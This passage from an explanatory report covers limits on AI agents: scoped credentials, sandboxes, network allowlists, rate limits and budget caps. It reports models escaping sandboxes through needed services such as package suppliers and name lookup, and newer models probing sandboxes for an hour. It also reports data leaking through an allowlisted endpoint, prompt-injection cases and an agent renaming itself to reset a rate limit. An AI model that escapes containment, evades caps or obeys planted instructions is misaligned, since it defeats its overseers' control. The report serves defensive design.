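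A hijacked agent can exploit this. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an email tells the agent to delete the message after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope correctly determines that the new plan needs permission to delete mail and asks the user to grant it. If the user refuses, the service never receives the deletion request. But if the user approves by reflex, the agent's scope expands to include deletion, so this part of the protection depends on the user's attention. In simulations of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests triggered a permission prompt, depending on the user's habits.

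### Permissions on the data itself

OAuth scopes usually limit the types of operation an agent can perform. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) also limits which data an operation can touch. For example, a user can let an agent read calendar events for June 2026 and nothing else. Each application supplies a function that determines which permissions a call requires, and AC4A allows the call only if the user's grants cover all of them.

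Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with an agent that booked a flight. With permission to read the user's June calendar, the agent could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights once the user allowed that, but could not book flight DL 1847 until the user permitted that particular booking. Even then, it could not read the user's credit card details. The same permissions applied in a web browser, where AC4A hid the forbidden parts of each page before the agent saw it.

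These are demonstrations, so they don't show how often AC4A would block useful work or miss a forbidden action. AC4A's protection also depends on the accuracy of its translation functions. If a calendar's function reports that a call reads only January when it reads to mid-February, AC4A will let the agent see the extra weeks. On web pages, anything unlabelled stays visible, and a redesign can break the labels. Sharma and Grossman consider this upkeep the system's biggest practical limitation.

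AC4A also leaves open who should choose the permissions. Users can write them by hand or have a model suggest them. In one mode, the model both chooses and grants any permissions the agent lacks. Sharma and Grossman call this mode "not secure at all" apart from the record it leaves.

MiniScope uses coarser permissions to avoid approval fatigue. Zhu and colleagues could have limited a Slack message to one recipient, but worried that users would face too many detailed requests. A template needs approval only once, so an operator who defines a recurring task in advance can avoid much of this trade-off. Templates don't help someone who asks a personal assistant for something different every hour.

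### Harm within the scope

No credential can prevent an agent from misusing a right that its task requires. The tidying agent, for example, can still delete its operator's own workloads. Sharma and Grossman describe a user who lets an agent change one calendar event and finds that the same permission lets it delete another event on that day. A permission that expired after one use would help, but the agent could still use it on the wrong event. Zhu and colleagues likewise say that MiniScope does not protect against attacks that stay within the granted permissions.

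Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Silverlock describes an agent that collects a payment company's report every night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. The agent is also allowed to contact the payment company's support desk about certain problems. Someone plants text in a ledger telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. Because the agent is permitted both to read the ledger and to contact support, an ordinary scoped credential would allow the leak.

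Silverlock narrows the agent's permissions as it works. When the agent requests the confidential report, the system withdraws the agent's access to the support desk before releasing the report. Nothing can restore that access during the task. The summary can contain only a status and some totals, with no free text that could hide account details. These limits stop the planted instruction from working even if the agent obeys it, but an agent that misreads the ledgers can still post the wrong totals.

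## What do sandboxes and network limits guarantee?

A scoped credential limits what an agent can do at the service that checks the credential. But the agent's commands also run on a machine that may have private files, forgotten tokens and an open internet connection. A sandbox limits what those commands can reach on the machine, and egress controls limit where they can send data.

### How a sandbox, a container and a virtual machine differ

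A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation works by changing what the program gets from these requests.

In an operating-system sandbox, a program still runs on the user's own kernel, but the kernel refuses some of its requests. Claude Code's sandbox works this way, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, shell commands can by default write only inside the project folder. Network traffic must go through a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy checks the name of each destination against a list of approved ones (an allowlist).

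A container gives a program its own view of the machine, with separate files, processes and network connections. The program can't open a file outside the container because the file doesn't exist in that view. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program out. When Claude runs code for claude.ai users, Anthropic runs that code in gVisor, a container system that handles most of a program's requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel.

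A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, supplies simulated hardware, and programs inside can access only the folders and connections it provides. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine would still have to get through the hypervisor, or through something connected to it, to reach the host.

If the boundary has no flaws, code inside it can't access anything outside except through approved exits, whatever the agent intends or has read. The boundary doesn't protect anything inside it or anything reachable through those exits.

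### Why file and network limits need each other

File limits and network limits each fail without the other. An agent that can read every file can't leak anything if it can't reach an outside address, but with an open network, one planted instruction is enough to make it send the user's access keys to a stranger. With a closed network but no file limits, the agent could alter a settings file or a program that something outside the sandbox later runs with network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* therefore treats both as necessary.

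By default, Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. Shell commands can read almost the whole computer unless the user or an administrator denies access to particular folders, so they could have read a token in an unrelated file, like the one that Cursor found at PocketOS. Only the network limit could have stopped them from using the token, and only if the cloud provider's address was not on the allowlist.

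### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic isolates its products differently, depending on who uses them and what the agent needs to reach.

| | Server container (claude.ai) | Local sandbox with prompts (Claude Code) | Local virtual machine (Claude Cowork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must pay attention while it runs | No user | A developer who can read shell commands | No user, for code inside the machine |
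| What the agent's code can change | Temporary files on Anthropic's servers | The project folder, plus whatever the user approves | The folders the user has shared |
| Cost of isolation | Starting a container | Very little delay | Starting a whole virtual machine |

The server container exposes the least but is the least useful for work on existing files, since it has no access to the user's computer and keeps nothing between sessions. Claude Code needs the user's files and tools, so Anthropic accepts a weaker boundary and relies on the developer to judge exceptions. Developers seem to change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, which still requires them to notice when it is going wrong.

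Most Cowork users can't judge shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgment. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant the agent an exception. Claude Code has such a program, and a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can get it to run a command outside the sandbox.

Anthropic later loosened Cowork's design. Any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the product unusable, so the company moved the agent's main loop onto the host and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect of this move minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs. The company also moved local tool servers, the programs that connect an agent to other software, onto the host because some of them have to work with programs there. The tool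 servers are a bigger exception because they run like any other software on the computer, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

### What 84% fewer prompts shows

Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in internal use. This is good evidence that, at least for Anthropic's staff, most of what the agent had asked permission to do was within the sandbox's limits.

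The reduction in prompts measures how often users are interrupted, not how much harm is prevented. Turning off every check would also eliminate prompts. The case for the sandbox's safety depends on its design, which prevents commands that run without a prompt from writing outside the project or contacting an unapproved address.

Such a command can still do damage inside the project. In the mode that removes prompts, shell commands can change files there without approval, even when the agent's own editing tool would need it. A developer who has no copy of the project elsewhere loses a check on those changes, though probably a weak one, since Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

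Fewer prompts might also make people read the remaining ones more carefully. Suppose a sandbox cuts the number of prompts in a session from 60 to about ten. If fatigue caused refusals to fall over a session in Anthropic's experiment, the developer would keep refusing dangerous requests at close to the early rate of about 17%. But nobody has measured this, and at that rate the developer would still approve more than four in five dangerous requests.

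The remaining prompts also matter more, because many of them ask for permission to leave the sandbox. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. A request to a new address also triggers a prompt, and the user's answer can permanently allow that address. In both cases, an enforced limit comes to depend on the user's attention. Administrators can remove both prompts by forbidding unsandboxed commands and automatically blocking unlisted addresses.

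They also need to change what happens when the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing. By default, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. An operator who stopped watching because they expected the sandbox to be running may miss the warning.

### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

In May 2026, Anthropic disclosed several failures in its containment. Three of them, which outside researchers had reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, happened before Claude Code's protections applied. The program read settings from a project folder at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The project's author could therefore use those settings to run code on the user's machine without the user's consent.

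Anthropic fixed all three by waiting for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the folder. It advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet. Complete mediation, the principle that every access needs a check, must cover what a program does while it is starting.

The trust prompt matters more after this fix. Claude Code combines the sandbox settings of the user, the project and the organisation, so a project can add to the list of folders that commands may change. A user who trusts the folder may also be accepting a looser sandbox.

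### An approved address grants everything available there

Another disclosed failure involved Cowork's network limit. Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its allowlist. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as intended, and the proxy let the data out because the destination was on the allowlist.

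Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities. It had previously thought of the entries as places that Claude could safely talk to. But approving an address approves every function that the service offers there, because a network filter that checks only destinations can't separate them. When the people who wrote the list approved the functions that Cowork needed, they also approved a function that accepts files for any account.

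The cluster-tidying agent has the same problem in a simpler form. It needs to contact the cluster's server to list workloads, and delete requests go to the same address. Once the operator approves that address, the network limit no longer protects other people's workloads. In the earlier illustration, the expected loss would still be 0.5 workloads per run and the worst case 500. Only limits on the credential, or some other check at the server, can prevent the deletions.

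A proxy that inspects the contents of requests can enforce a narrower limit. Anthropic added one to Cowork that lets a request through to its servers only if it carries the session token issued to that particular virtual machine, so requests with the token of an attacker's account are blocked. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. But Anthropic says only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would keep working if an agent took full control of the virtual machine, and the proxy is presumably not one of them.

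Claude Code's web version applies a similar check to code changes. A proxy confirms that the agent is sending its changes to the agreed branch of the project, and only then attaches the real credential, which never enters the sandbox. The standard proxy for Claude Code on a user's own machine is much less precise, because it relies on the destination name that the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to disguise where it is connecting, and that approving a large site where anyone can post material can let data leak out.

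### Why the newer parts failed

Anthropic says that the standard components it used, including gVisor and the hypervisors, held in all of these deployments, while its own additions had flaws. Its explanation is that capable attackers have spent years testing the standard tools, and the tools' developers have fixed the flaws they found. A proxy that one company wrote for one product has had very little of that testing.

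This is probably part of the reason, but the custom parts also had a harder job. A hypervisor keeps a program away from the host's memory and files, whatever the program is for. Cowork's proxy had to distinguish legitimate uploads from theft when both went to the same address. No standard component could have done that, because the distinction depends on how the product works. Without custom parts, a company would have had to leave the address fully open or break the product.

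It therefore makes sense to use standard isolation tools and focus most of the testing on the parts that have to be custom. Outsiders can help with testing only if they know how a product works. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products are rarely documented thoroughly enough to show how far to trust them, and praises Anthropic's account as an exception. Anthropic has also published the code for Claude Code's sandbox.

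### When the user makes the harmful request

Anthropic's phishing exercise, in which Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs, is the clearest example of why it matters that a network limit applies regardless of intent. The prompt had reached an employee in what looked like an ordinary email from a colleague asking for help. With 25 runs, the true rate for this prompt could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, and the result does not show how often similar prompts would succeed.

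Defences that look for a mismatch between the user's request and the agent's action had nothing to detect, because the user had pasted in the request. A permission prompt would have gone to the same employee, who had already decided to trust the email. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have complied too.

An egress limit checks only whether the destination is on the allowlist. The researcher's address would not have been on it, so the limit would have blocked the transfer. A file limit that hid the credentials would also have worked. A reviewer could also apply a rule that ignores intent, as auto mode does for secrets, but it would have to recognise the data as secret each time.

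Claude Code's default sandbox might not have been enough, though. It lets commands read most of the computer, and it asks the user about unknown addresses. Here the user was the employee, who wanted the task to finish. For the protection not to depend on the employee, somebody would have had to deny access to the credentials folder or set the proxy to refuse unknown addresses without asking.

The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise because staff posted it in Slack, the company's messaging system, which some of Anthropic's internal agents read. After somebody pointed this out, the staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

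### Models that look for a way out

A sandbox can seem stronger than it is if the agents inside never test it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a sandbox's limits, while a newer one, trained for very long tasks, often kept trying. In one evaluation, the newer model searched for an hour before it found a weakness that let it post its results on a public site. Older models had stayed inside the same sandbox partly because they gave up.

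OpenAI had a far more serious failure in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages to the test environment, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's later changes.

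In August, OpenAI announced stronger isolation in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It designed the new network controls so that an agent could not reach the internet by compromising just one workload or supporting service. The company also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

An agent got out again on 20 September, during a training task that involved searching for information. Its environment was supposed to have no internet access, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the agent reached a public chatbot through the service that translates website names into numeric addresses. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network restrictions and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

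This was the same class of failure as the July incident and the Cowork upload. Each time, the way out was a service that the environment needed: a supplier of software packages, a name lookup and the product's own servers. Operators looking for such gaps should start by listing what the sandbox has to contact, because they can't simply close those connections.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September agent within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown had failed. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August for its most serious alerts, staff should pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Following this procedure would have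 paused the run about two hours sooner.

OpenAI set out its revised controls on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models behind three boundaries. A sandbox restricts what the model can do, a virtual machine separates the work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers for the kind of gap that the September agent used.

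According to 日本時事新聞, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the work and alerts the security team. A central system called Control Room can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room itself fails, output from the most advanced models in research stops too. By contrast, Claude Code's default is to keep running commands if the sandbox can't start.

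If these controls had worked in September, and detection had again taken 15 minutes, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of roughly two and three-quarter hours. The automatic stop is an enforced control, but it acts only after monitoring detects a problem. The offline network does not depend on detection, as long as it has no gaps.

OpenAI keeps looking for gaps by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. These results qualify Anthropic's experience that standard isolation held. Years of testing by human attackers are less reassuring against models, which are a new kind of attacker and can search for much longer. KSL's *OpenAI resumes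 frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

The number of agents matters too. OpenAI has used 10,000 of them together on a single mathematical problem. If each had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is

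1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. Copies of one model tend to try similar things, so the real chance would probably be lower. Still, a boundary that holds against one agent for an afternoon may not hold against thousands for a week.

OpenAI applies its strictest isolation only during research. When employees start using a model for ordinary work, before its public release, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack and source code. OpenAI then relies more on automatic review, monitoring and the model's training, because a model without those connections could not do much of the work.

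### What isolation hides from security teams

Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to look for suspicious activity. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, because the isolation that restricts Claude's access to the rest of the computer also blocks the software. Everything Claude's code does appears to the software as one running program.

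Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as watching it live. The logs may not reveal an attack either. If planted text leads an agent to send data through an approved service, they show only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, although this slows the agent down and doesn't catch everything.

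OpenAI could see its September agent's behaviour despite the isolation because it runs the model and can monitor the model's output outside the sandbox. A company running Cowork on employees' laptops does not control the model's servers, so it depends on whatever logs Anthropic provides. An operating-system sandbox hides less, because commands inside it run as ordinary host processes, which security software can observe. Some security teams may reasonably prefer that weaker boundary, particularly if they must monitor every machine live.

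## What do budget caps and rate limits guarantee?

An agent can do a lot of damage with access it legitimately needs. In 2026, Malhotra described a case from his team's work on Anthropic's build and testing systems. A cleanup agent listed the workloads it believed nobody needed any more and prepared to delete them. One stage of its command came out empty, which removed the filter, so the command matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 of them in 90 seconds, affecting roughly 20 engineers. Some were long training jobs that may not have had a saved copy.

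The agent was using Malhotra's token, and he had the right to delete workloads, so the cluster's server did not refuse. Removing that right from the agent would have prevented the incident, but a person would eventually have had to run a legitimate deletion for it. Malhotra complains that permissions are all or nothing. A token that can delete one workload in a namespace can usually delete all of them.

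After the incident, a neighbouring team added the hourly cap described earlier, with a separate count for each kind of resource in each namespace. The allowance replenishes over time, so routine cleanup needs no approval. An agent that has used up its allowance can only ask a person to run the command, because the human override does not work in the agent's session.

### How a token bucket limits damage

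Many rate limiters use an algorithm called the token bucket. It comes from network engineering, where Shenker and Wroclawski (1997), in *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements*, specified it with two numbers, a refill rate r and a bucket size b. The tokens are just permits to act, unrelated to access tokens or to the units of text that a model processes. For deletions, it works like this:

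1. The bucket starts full, with b tokens.
2. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r. If the bucket is full, they are lost.
3. Each deletion removes one token.
4. If the bucket is empty, the limiter refuses the deletion or makes it wait.

The bucket holds at most b tokens at the start of any period of length T, and at most rT more arrive during it. Since every action uses up a token, the number of actions in that period is

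N(T) ≤ b + rT

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, proves the same bound for data packets. The bound does not depend on the sender's behavior or, for an agent, on the model's reasoning.

Suppose the cluster had used a single token bucket with capacity b = 20 and refill rate r = 20 tokens an hour. Half a token would have arrived in 90 seconds, making the bound 20.5, so the agent could have deleted at most 20 workloads instead of about 200. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the loop after a few tens of deletions.

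That result depends on what the bucket counts. The textbook describes a common variant that uses one token per byte rather than one per packet. A deletion cap similarly needs to count workloads rather than requests. If one request can delete 200 workloads by naming a pattern, it has to use 200 tokens, or the cap will allow all 200 deletions as a single action.

The guarantee also depends on the number of buckets. If each sender has its own bucket, the textbook's bound for all senders together is the bound for one multiplied by the number of senders. Caps on individual namespaces add up in the same way. If the 200 workloads had been spread evenly over 20 namespaces, one for each engineer affected, the agent would have deleted ten in each, and a cap of 20 per namespace would not have stopped any of the deletions. A cap per namespace limits how much each engineer can lose, but limiting the total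 damage also requires a cap on each agent's total deletions.

### The time a person needs to respond

After using 20 tokens in the first few seconds, the agent in this example could still delete another workload every three minutes. It could have deleted 40 after an hour and all 200 after nine hours. If somebody stops the agent after time T, it can have deleted at most b + rT workloads.

An operator can use the same formula to choose the numbers. Suppose losing 30 workloads would be tolerable. If someone always responds within half an hour, a bucket of 20 that refills at 20 an hour is just strict enough, since 20 + 20 × 0.5 = 30. If an accident on a Friday evening might go unnoticed for 12 hours, the refill rate would have to be

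(30 − 20) / 12 ≈ 0.83 an hour

or fewer than one deletion an hour, which would make the agent nearly useless for a large cleanup once it had used up its first 20 deletions. One alternative is to leave the bucket empty until a person has looked at what happened. This turns the rate limit into a budget cap, with r = 0.

Simpler limiters count actions in a fixed window, such as a clock hour, and reset the count when the next window starts. This allows up to twice the cap in a short time. Appwrite, a developer-tools company, explains that a client limited to 100 requests a minute can send 100 at the end of one minute and 100 more at the start of the next. With a fixed window of 20 deletions an hour, a 90-second accident that straddled the hour could have deleted 40 workloads. The token bucket also allows up to 40 deletions in an hour, but it spreads the second 20 over the hour, so a person has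 a chance to intervene.

Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes a remedy Cloudflare adopted. The limiter keeps the previous window's count and assumes that those requests arrived evenly. Fifteen seconds into a minute, it adds three-quarters of the previous minute's count to the current one. With 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 so far in this one, the estimate for the past 60 seconds is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5. In an analysis of 400 million requests, this method wrongly allowed or refused 0.003% of them. In the straddled-hour example, it would have allowed about one more deletion after the hour changed, instead of 20.

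### Tripwires for patterns that no single action reveals

The time T includes the time it takes anyone to notice. To help with this, Malhotra's team uses tripwires, which are alerts on an agent's total activity rather than on single actions. One tripwire counted how many investigations into failed test jobs an agent opened each hour. It alerted the engineer on duty on the morning, described earlier, when dozens of investigations turned out to concern one infrastructure fault. Each investigation looked reasonable on its own, so someone answering a permission prompt or a reviewer judging one tool call at a time would have had little reason to object.

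A tripwire alerts a person but does not stop the action. Malhotra compares it to a smoke detector and adds that it is useless if nobody sees the alarm. It is an attention-dependent control, but it requires less attention than a permission prompt because it alerts a person only when something unusual has happened. It also requires no advance list of what the agent will need, which makes it suitable for actions where a mistake does little harm. For deletions, it works best with a cap. Without one, the 200 workloads would have been gone before anyone could read the alert.

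### Caps on spending

Agents also do damage by spending money, because each step in the loop is a paid call to a model. According to Web Directions' conference report *The economics broke* (2026), the speaker Anannya Roy Chowdhury said that a weekend demonstration with two agents had cost her $1,847. The report explains that costs compound when several agents work together, partly because they repeatedly process the same context.

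An operator can cap spending at several levels, each of which catches a different failure:

- A cap on one call limits how much text the model can produce before it has to stop.
- A cap on a run covers everything an agent does for one task, including retries and any other agents it starts.
- A cap on an agent covers all of its runs over a period such as a day, and so catches a task that keeps restarting.
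- A cap on an account covers every agent that bills to it.

Suppose the caps are $5 a run, $50 a day for each agent and $1,000 a month for the account. A run stuck in a loop costs at most $5. If the agent restarts every time it fails, the loss is at most $50 a day. With only the account cap, the same loop could use up the month's $1,000 and stop every other agent that shares the account.

An alert and a stop may use the same spending threshold, but only the stop limits spending without human action. An agent that spends $20 an hour and triggers a $50 alert at midnight will have spent $210 by eight in the morning if nobody intervenes. A stop would refuse the agent's next call once it reached the threshold. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* therefore recommends checking limits before each call, for each cycle of the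 agent's loop, each task and each day, and keeping those checks outside the agent's own loop.

Caps can also leave out much of what the user pays for. By default, an AWS service for running agents ends a run after 75 cycles or an hour but sets no token cap. Operators can add one, but it counts only the tokens that the model generates, according to AWS's technical reference. The provider also charges for input, and an agent typically resends its growing context with every call. If each of 75 calls sent 100,000 tokens at an assumed $3 per million, the input alone would cost $22.50, and none of it would count toward the cap.

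### How parallel calls overspend

Even a cap that counts everything can fail if an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose a run has a cap of $50 and has already spent $49. It starts 20 calls in parallel, each of which will cost $2. Before each call, the limiter checks that spending is still below $50. No call has finished yet, so every check reads $49 and passes. The total becomes

$49 + 20 × $2 = $89

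If the agent had made the calls one after another, the first would have taken the total to $51, and the limiter would have blocked the other 19.

The overspending comes from the delay between checking the total and updating it, so including the price of the next call in the check is not enough to fix it. At $49 the limiter would block all 20 calls, but at $48 each call would seem to fit exactly, and together they would bring the total to $88.

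A limiter can close that gap by reserving money before each call:

1. It works out the most the call could cost, from the length of the input, the maximum length of the output and their prices.
2. In one indivisible operation, it checks that this amount fits within what is left and sets it aside. No other call can read the total in between.
3. It sends the call, or refuses it if the money does not fit.
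4. When the call finishes, it records the actual cost and releases the rest.

At $49, no $2 reservation fits, so the total stays at $49. At $40, five calls reserve $2 each, and the limiter refuses the other 15. If the five calls cost $1.20 each, the total is $46, and there is room for two more. Spending never exceeds $50, provided the estimate in the first step really is the maximum. However, the limiter sometimes refuses calls that would have fitted, because it has set aside money that other calls do not use.

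Microsoft found a related bug while building TokenOps, an open-source system that controls spending within a run. In a test, one agent did research and a second agent summarised its findings. The run had one budget, but each agent counted its own spending from zero. With a cap of $2, the pair could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed this by keeping one ledger for the whole run, which both agents read and update.

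Delay is still a problem with a shared ledger. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the total before each call and updates the shared total afterwards. This makes the check fast, but the local copy can be briefly out of date. A stricter setting reads the shared total each time, which requires a network request. TokenOps can also cap the number of calls in progress at once, which limits the possible overspending even when the total is out of date. With at most three $2 calls at a time, the run in the example could reach $55 but not $89.

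### How the systems differ

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) takes a different approach to sharing. An agent receives a budget for each kind of resource and can pass parts of it to other agents. The parts can never add up to more than the agent received, so no agent needs to know what the others are using. AWS offers two kinds of limit at its gateway, a proxy between agents and their tools and models. One is an ordinary rate limit (AWS, *Add rate limits to a gateway*). The other bases each decision on what has already happened in the same session (AWS, *Temporal policies*).

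| System | What it limits | Over what period | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenOps | Money, steps and parallel calls | Usually one run | It makes later calls cheaper, then halts the run until an operator resumes it |
| Agent Contracts | Tokens, calls, searches, money and time | One task, including parts passed to other agents | The task ends |
| AWS rate limits | Requests, tokens and open connections | A second or a minute | The gateway refuses until the allowance returns |
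| AWS temporal policies | Number of calls, or a sum such as money transferred | Up to 24 hours in one session | The gateway refuses the call |

AWS's rate limits are a poor fit for the deletion incident because AWS's *Rate limit metrics* lists only seconds and minutes as periods for requests. A limit of one deletion a minute would have held the agent to two or three in 90 seconds instead of 20. But it allows 60 an hour, so the agent could have deleted all 200 workloads in less than three and a half hours. A temporal policy can count over a longer period. In an example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a session can transfer less than $3,000 in five minutes, so the gateway allows two transfers of $1,000 and refuses the third. This catches an agent that stays below an approval threshold by making many small payments.

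AWS's rate limits also fail open by default. A request goes through if the counting service is unavailable or the gateway cannot match the request to a count. AWS warns customers not to rely on these limits alone for security. Failing open is sensible for managing traffic because it keeps a business running when a counter breaks. But it also leaves the number of deletions unlimited during an outage, so an operator who wants a guarantee needs a limiter that rejects requests it cannot count.

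Token limits have another weakness. The gateway can only estimate a call's input in advance and records the true number of tokens after the response, so usage can exceed the limit in the meantime. Ye and Tan describe the same problem in their own system, where the exact cost of a call is unknown until it finishes, so a cap can prevent the next call but not undo the current one. They recommend limiting output length to keep any single overrun small.

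### Do caps save money without losing work?

Microsoft reports results for 27 trials with two existing agent systems, Browser Use and MetaGPT. Without any controls, the runs cost 6.8 cents on average, and 18 of the 27 finished within the cap. With TokenOps, the average fell to 1.4 cents and 26 finished. *FinOps for AI Agents* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), a talk on TokenOps by two Microsoft engineers, gives almost the same completion rates but compares them with simple throttling, so it is unclear whether TokenOps does better than a simpler limit. Finishing within the cap also does not mean that the agent's answer was right. The trials included stress tests with plenty of waste to remove, so ordinary work may benefit less.

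TokenOps guarantees its budget cap by halting the run, but most of its rules are meant to keep the run going. At about 80% of the budget, for example, it can switch to a cheaper model and add an instruction to answer from what the agent already has. The switch is enforced, but the instruction is only text that the agent may ignore.

It is easy to credit a cap with savings that came from something else, as Ye and Tan's main experiment shows. One agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a cap of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem, 90% less than the 34,606 they used with six rounds and no token cap. But the average capped run used only 7% of its token budget, and usage varied so little that few runs, if any, can have come near the limit. Most of the saving probably came from having fewer rounds and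 from prompts that told the capped agents how much of their budget remained. Some uncapped runs also used so many tokens that they inflated the average, and a cap is meant to prevent such runs.

The agents with the cap solved 52.9% of the problems, and the others solved 60.0%. Ye and Tan note that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but with only 70 problems, the true effect could plausibly range from a slight improvement to a loss of about 16 percentage points. A 90% cut in cost would be worth a seven-point loss to many users, but the experiment does not show that the cap leaves performance unchanged.

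A second experiment tested shared budgets with three agents that researched 50 topics. Ye and Tan report zero violations, meaning that the budgets the agents passed on never exceeded the total. Agents could still exceed their own shares, and one with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it, an overrun of 40%. If a system counts calls only after they finish, the total has to include some slack for such overruns.

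### A count needs an identity the agent cannot change

A limiter must assign each action to a bucket. If the agent supplies its own name with each request, it can get a full bucket by changing the name. In Malhotra's example, an agent that has used up the allowance for "Sachin" calls itself "Sachin two" and continues. An agent may do this without bad intentions if it keeps trying to finish its task after a refusal and finds that a new name works.

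Malhotra's team prevents this with a proxy beside each agent session. The proxy holds the real credentials and stamps every outgoing request with an identity that the agent can't edit. When the agent starts a job on the cluster, the cluster labels the job with that identity, and any jobs it starts inherit the label. The caps and tripwires use the same label. The override for people needs it too, because the cluster must distinguish agents' requests from people's to refuse agents the override. It could not have distinguished them in the original incident, because the agent was using Malhotra's token.

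Inheritance prevents the multiplication described earlier. If every new job or sub-agent received its own bucket of 20, an agent could start ten of them and delete 200 workloads at once without changing its name. Counting all their deletions against the session that started them keeps the total at 20. Ye and Tan's rule for passing on budgets achieves the same result by dividing the allowance instead of pooling it.

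AWS's temporal policies have this gap. The caller chooses the session's ID, and a new session starts with an empty history. AWS's announcement, *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, presents the policies as a boundary that holds however anyone prompts the agent. The technical documentation warns that a caller who controls the session ID can reset the count. Whether the boundary holds therefore depends on who sets the ID. If the harness sets it and the model can only request tool calls, the model can't start a new session. If the agent can run its own code and send requests to the gateway directly, the limit holds only if the agent keeps using the same ID. AWS's ordinary rate limits can use the caller's login identity instead, which is harder to change.

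Even if a trusted component labels each request with the sender's identity, an agent that finds a second credential, as Cursor did at PocketOS, could send requests under another identity with its own full rate-limit allowance.

### What a count leaves out

Under a cap of 20 deletions, deleting an abandoned test counts the same as deleting a month-long training job. In the incident, the agent could still have deleted the 20 most valuable workloads on the cluster before reaching the cap. Weighting deletions can help a little. An operator could deduct more tokens for deleting workloads that have run for a long time, or allow fewer deletions in shared namespaces than in the agent's own, as Malhotra suggests. But somebody has to know in advance which workloads are valuable and label them correctly.

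The bound b + rT is useful when damage grows with the number of actions, but some disasters take only one action. The agent at PocketOS deleted one storage volume, which even a limit of one deletion a day would have allowed. When a single action can cause all the damage, only a cap of zero prevents it, which is the same as withholding the permission. Spending caps have a similar limitation, since an agent can delete a database for a fraction of a cent.

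A cap can also cause harm by stopping work in the middle. Suppose the tidying agent is moving 60 workloads to a new configuration by deleting all the old copies before starting the new ones. If its bucket holds 20 tokens, it will stop with 20 workloads missing and 40 unchanged. The bucket would take two hours to refill, and nobody could use the missing workloads in the meantime. Microsoft warns that halting a legitimate run can cause the outage the operator wanted to avoid, and uses a halt only as a last resort.

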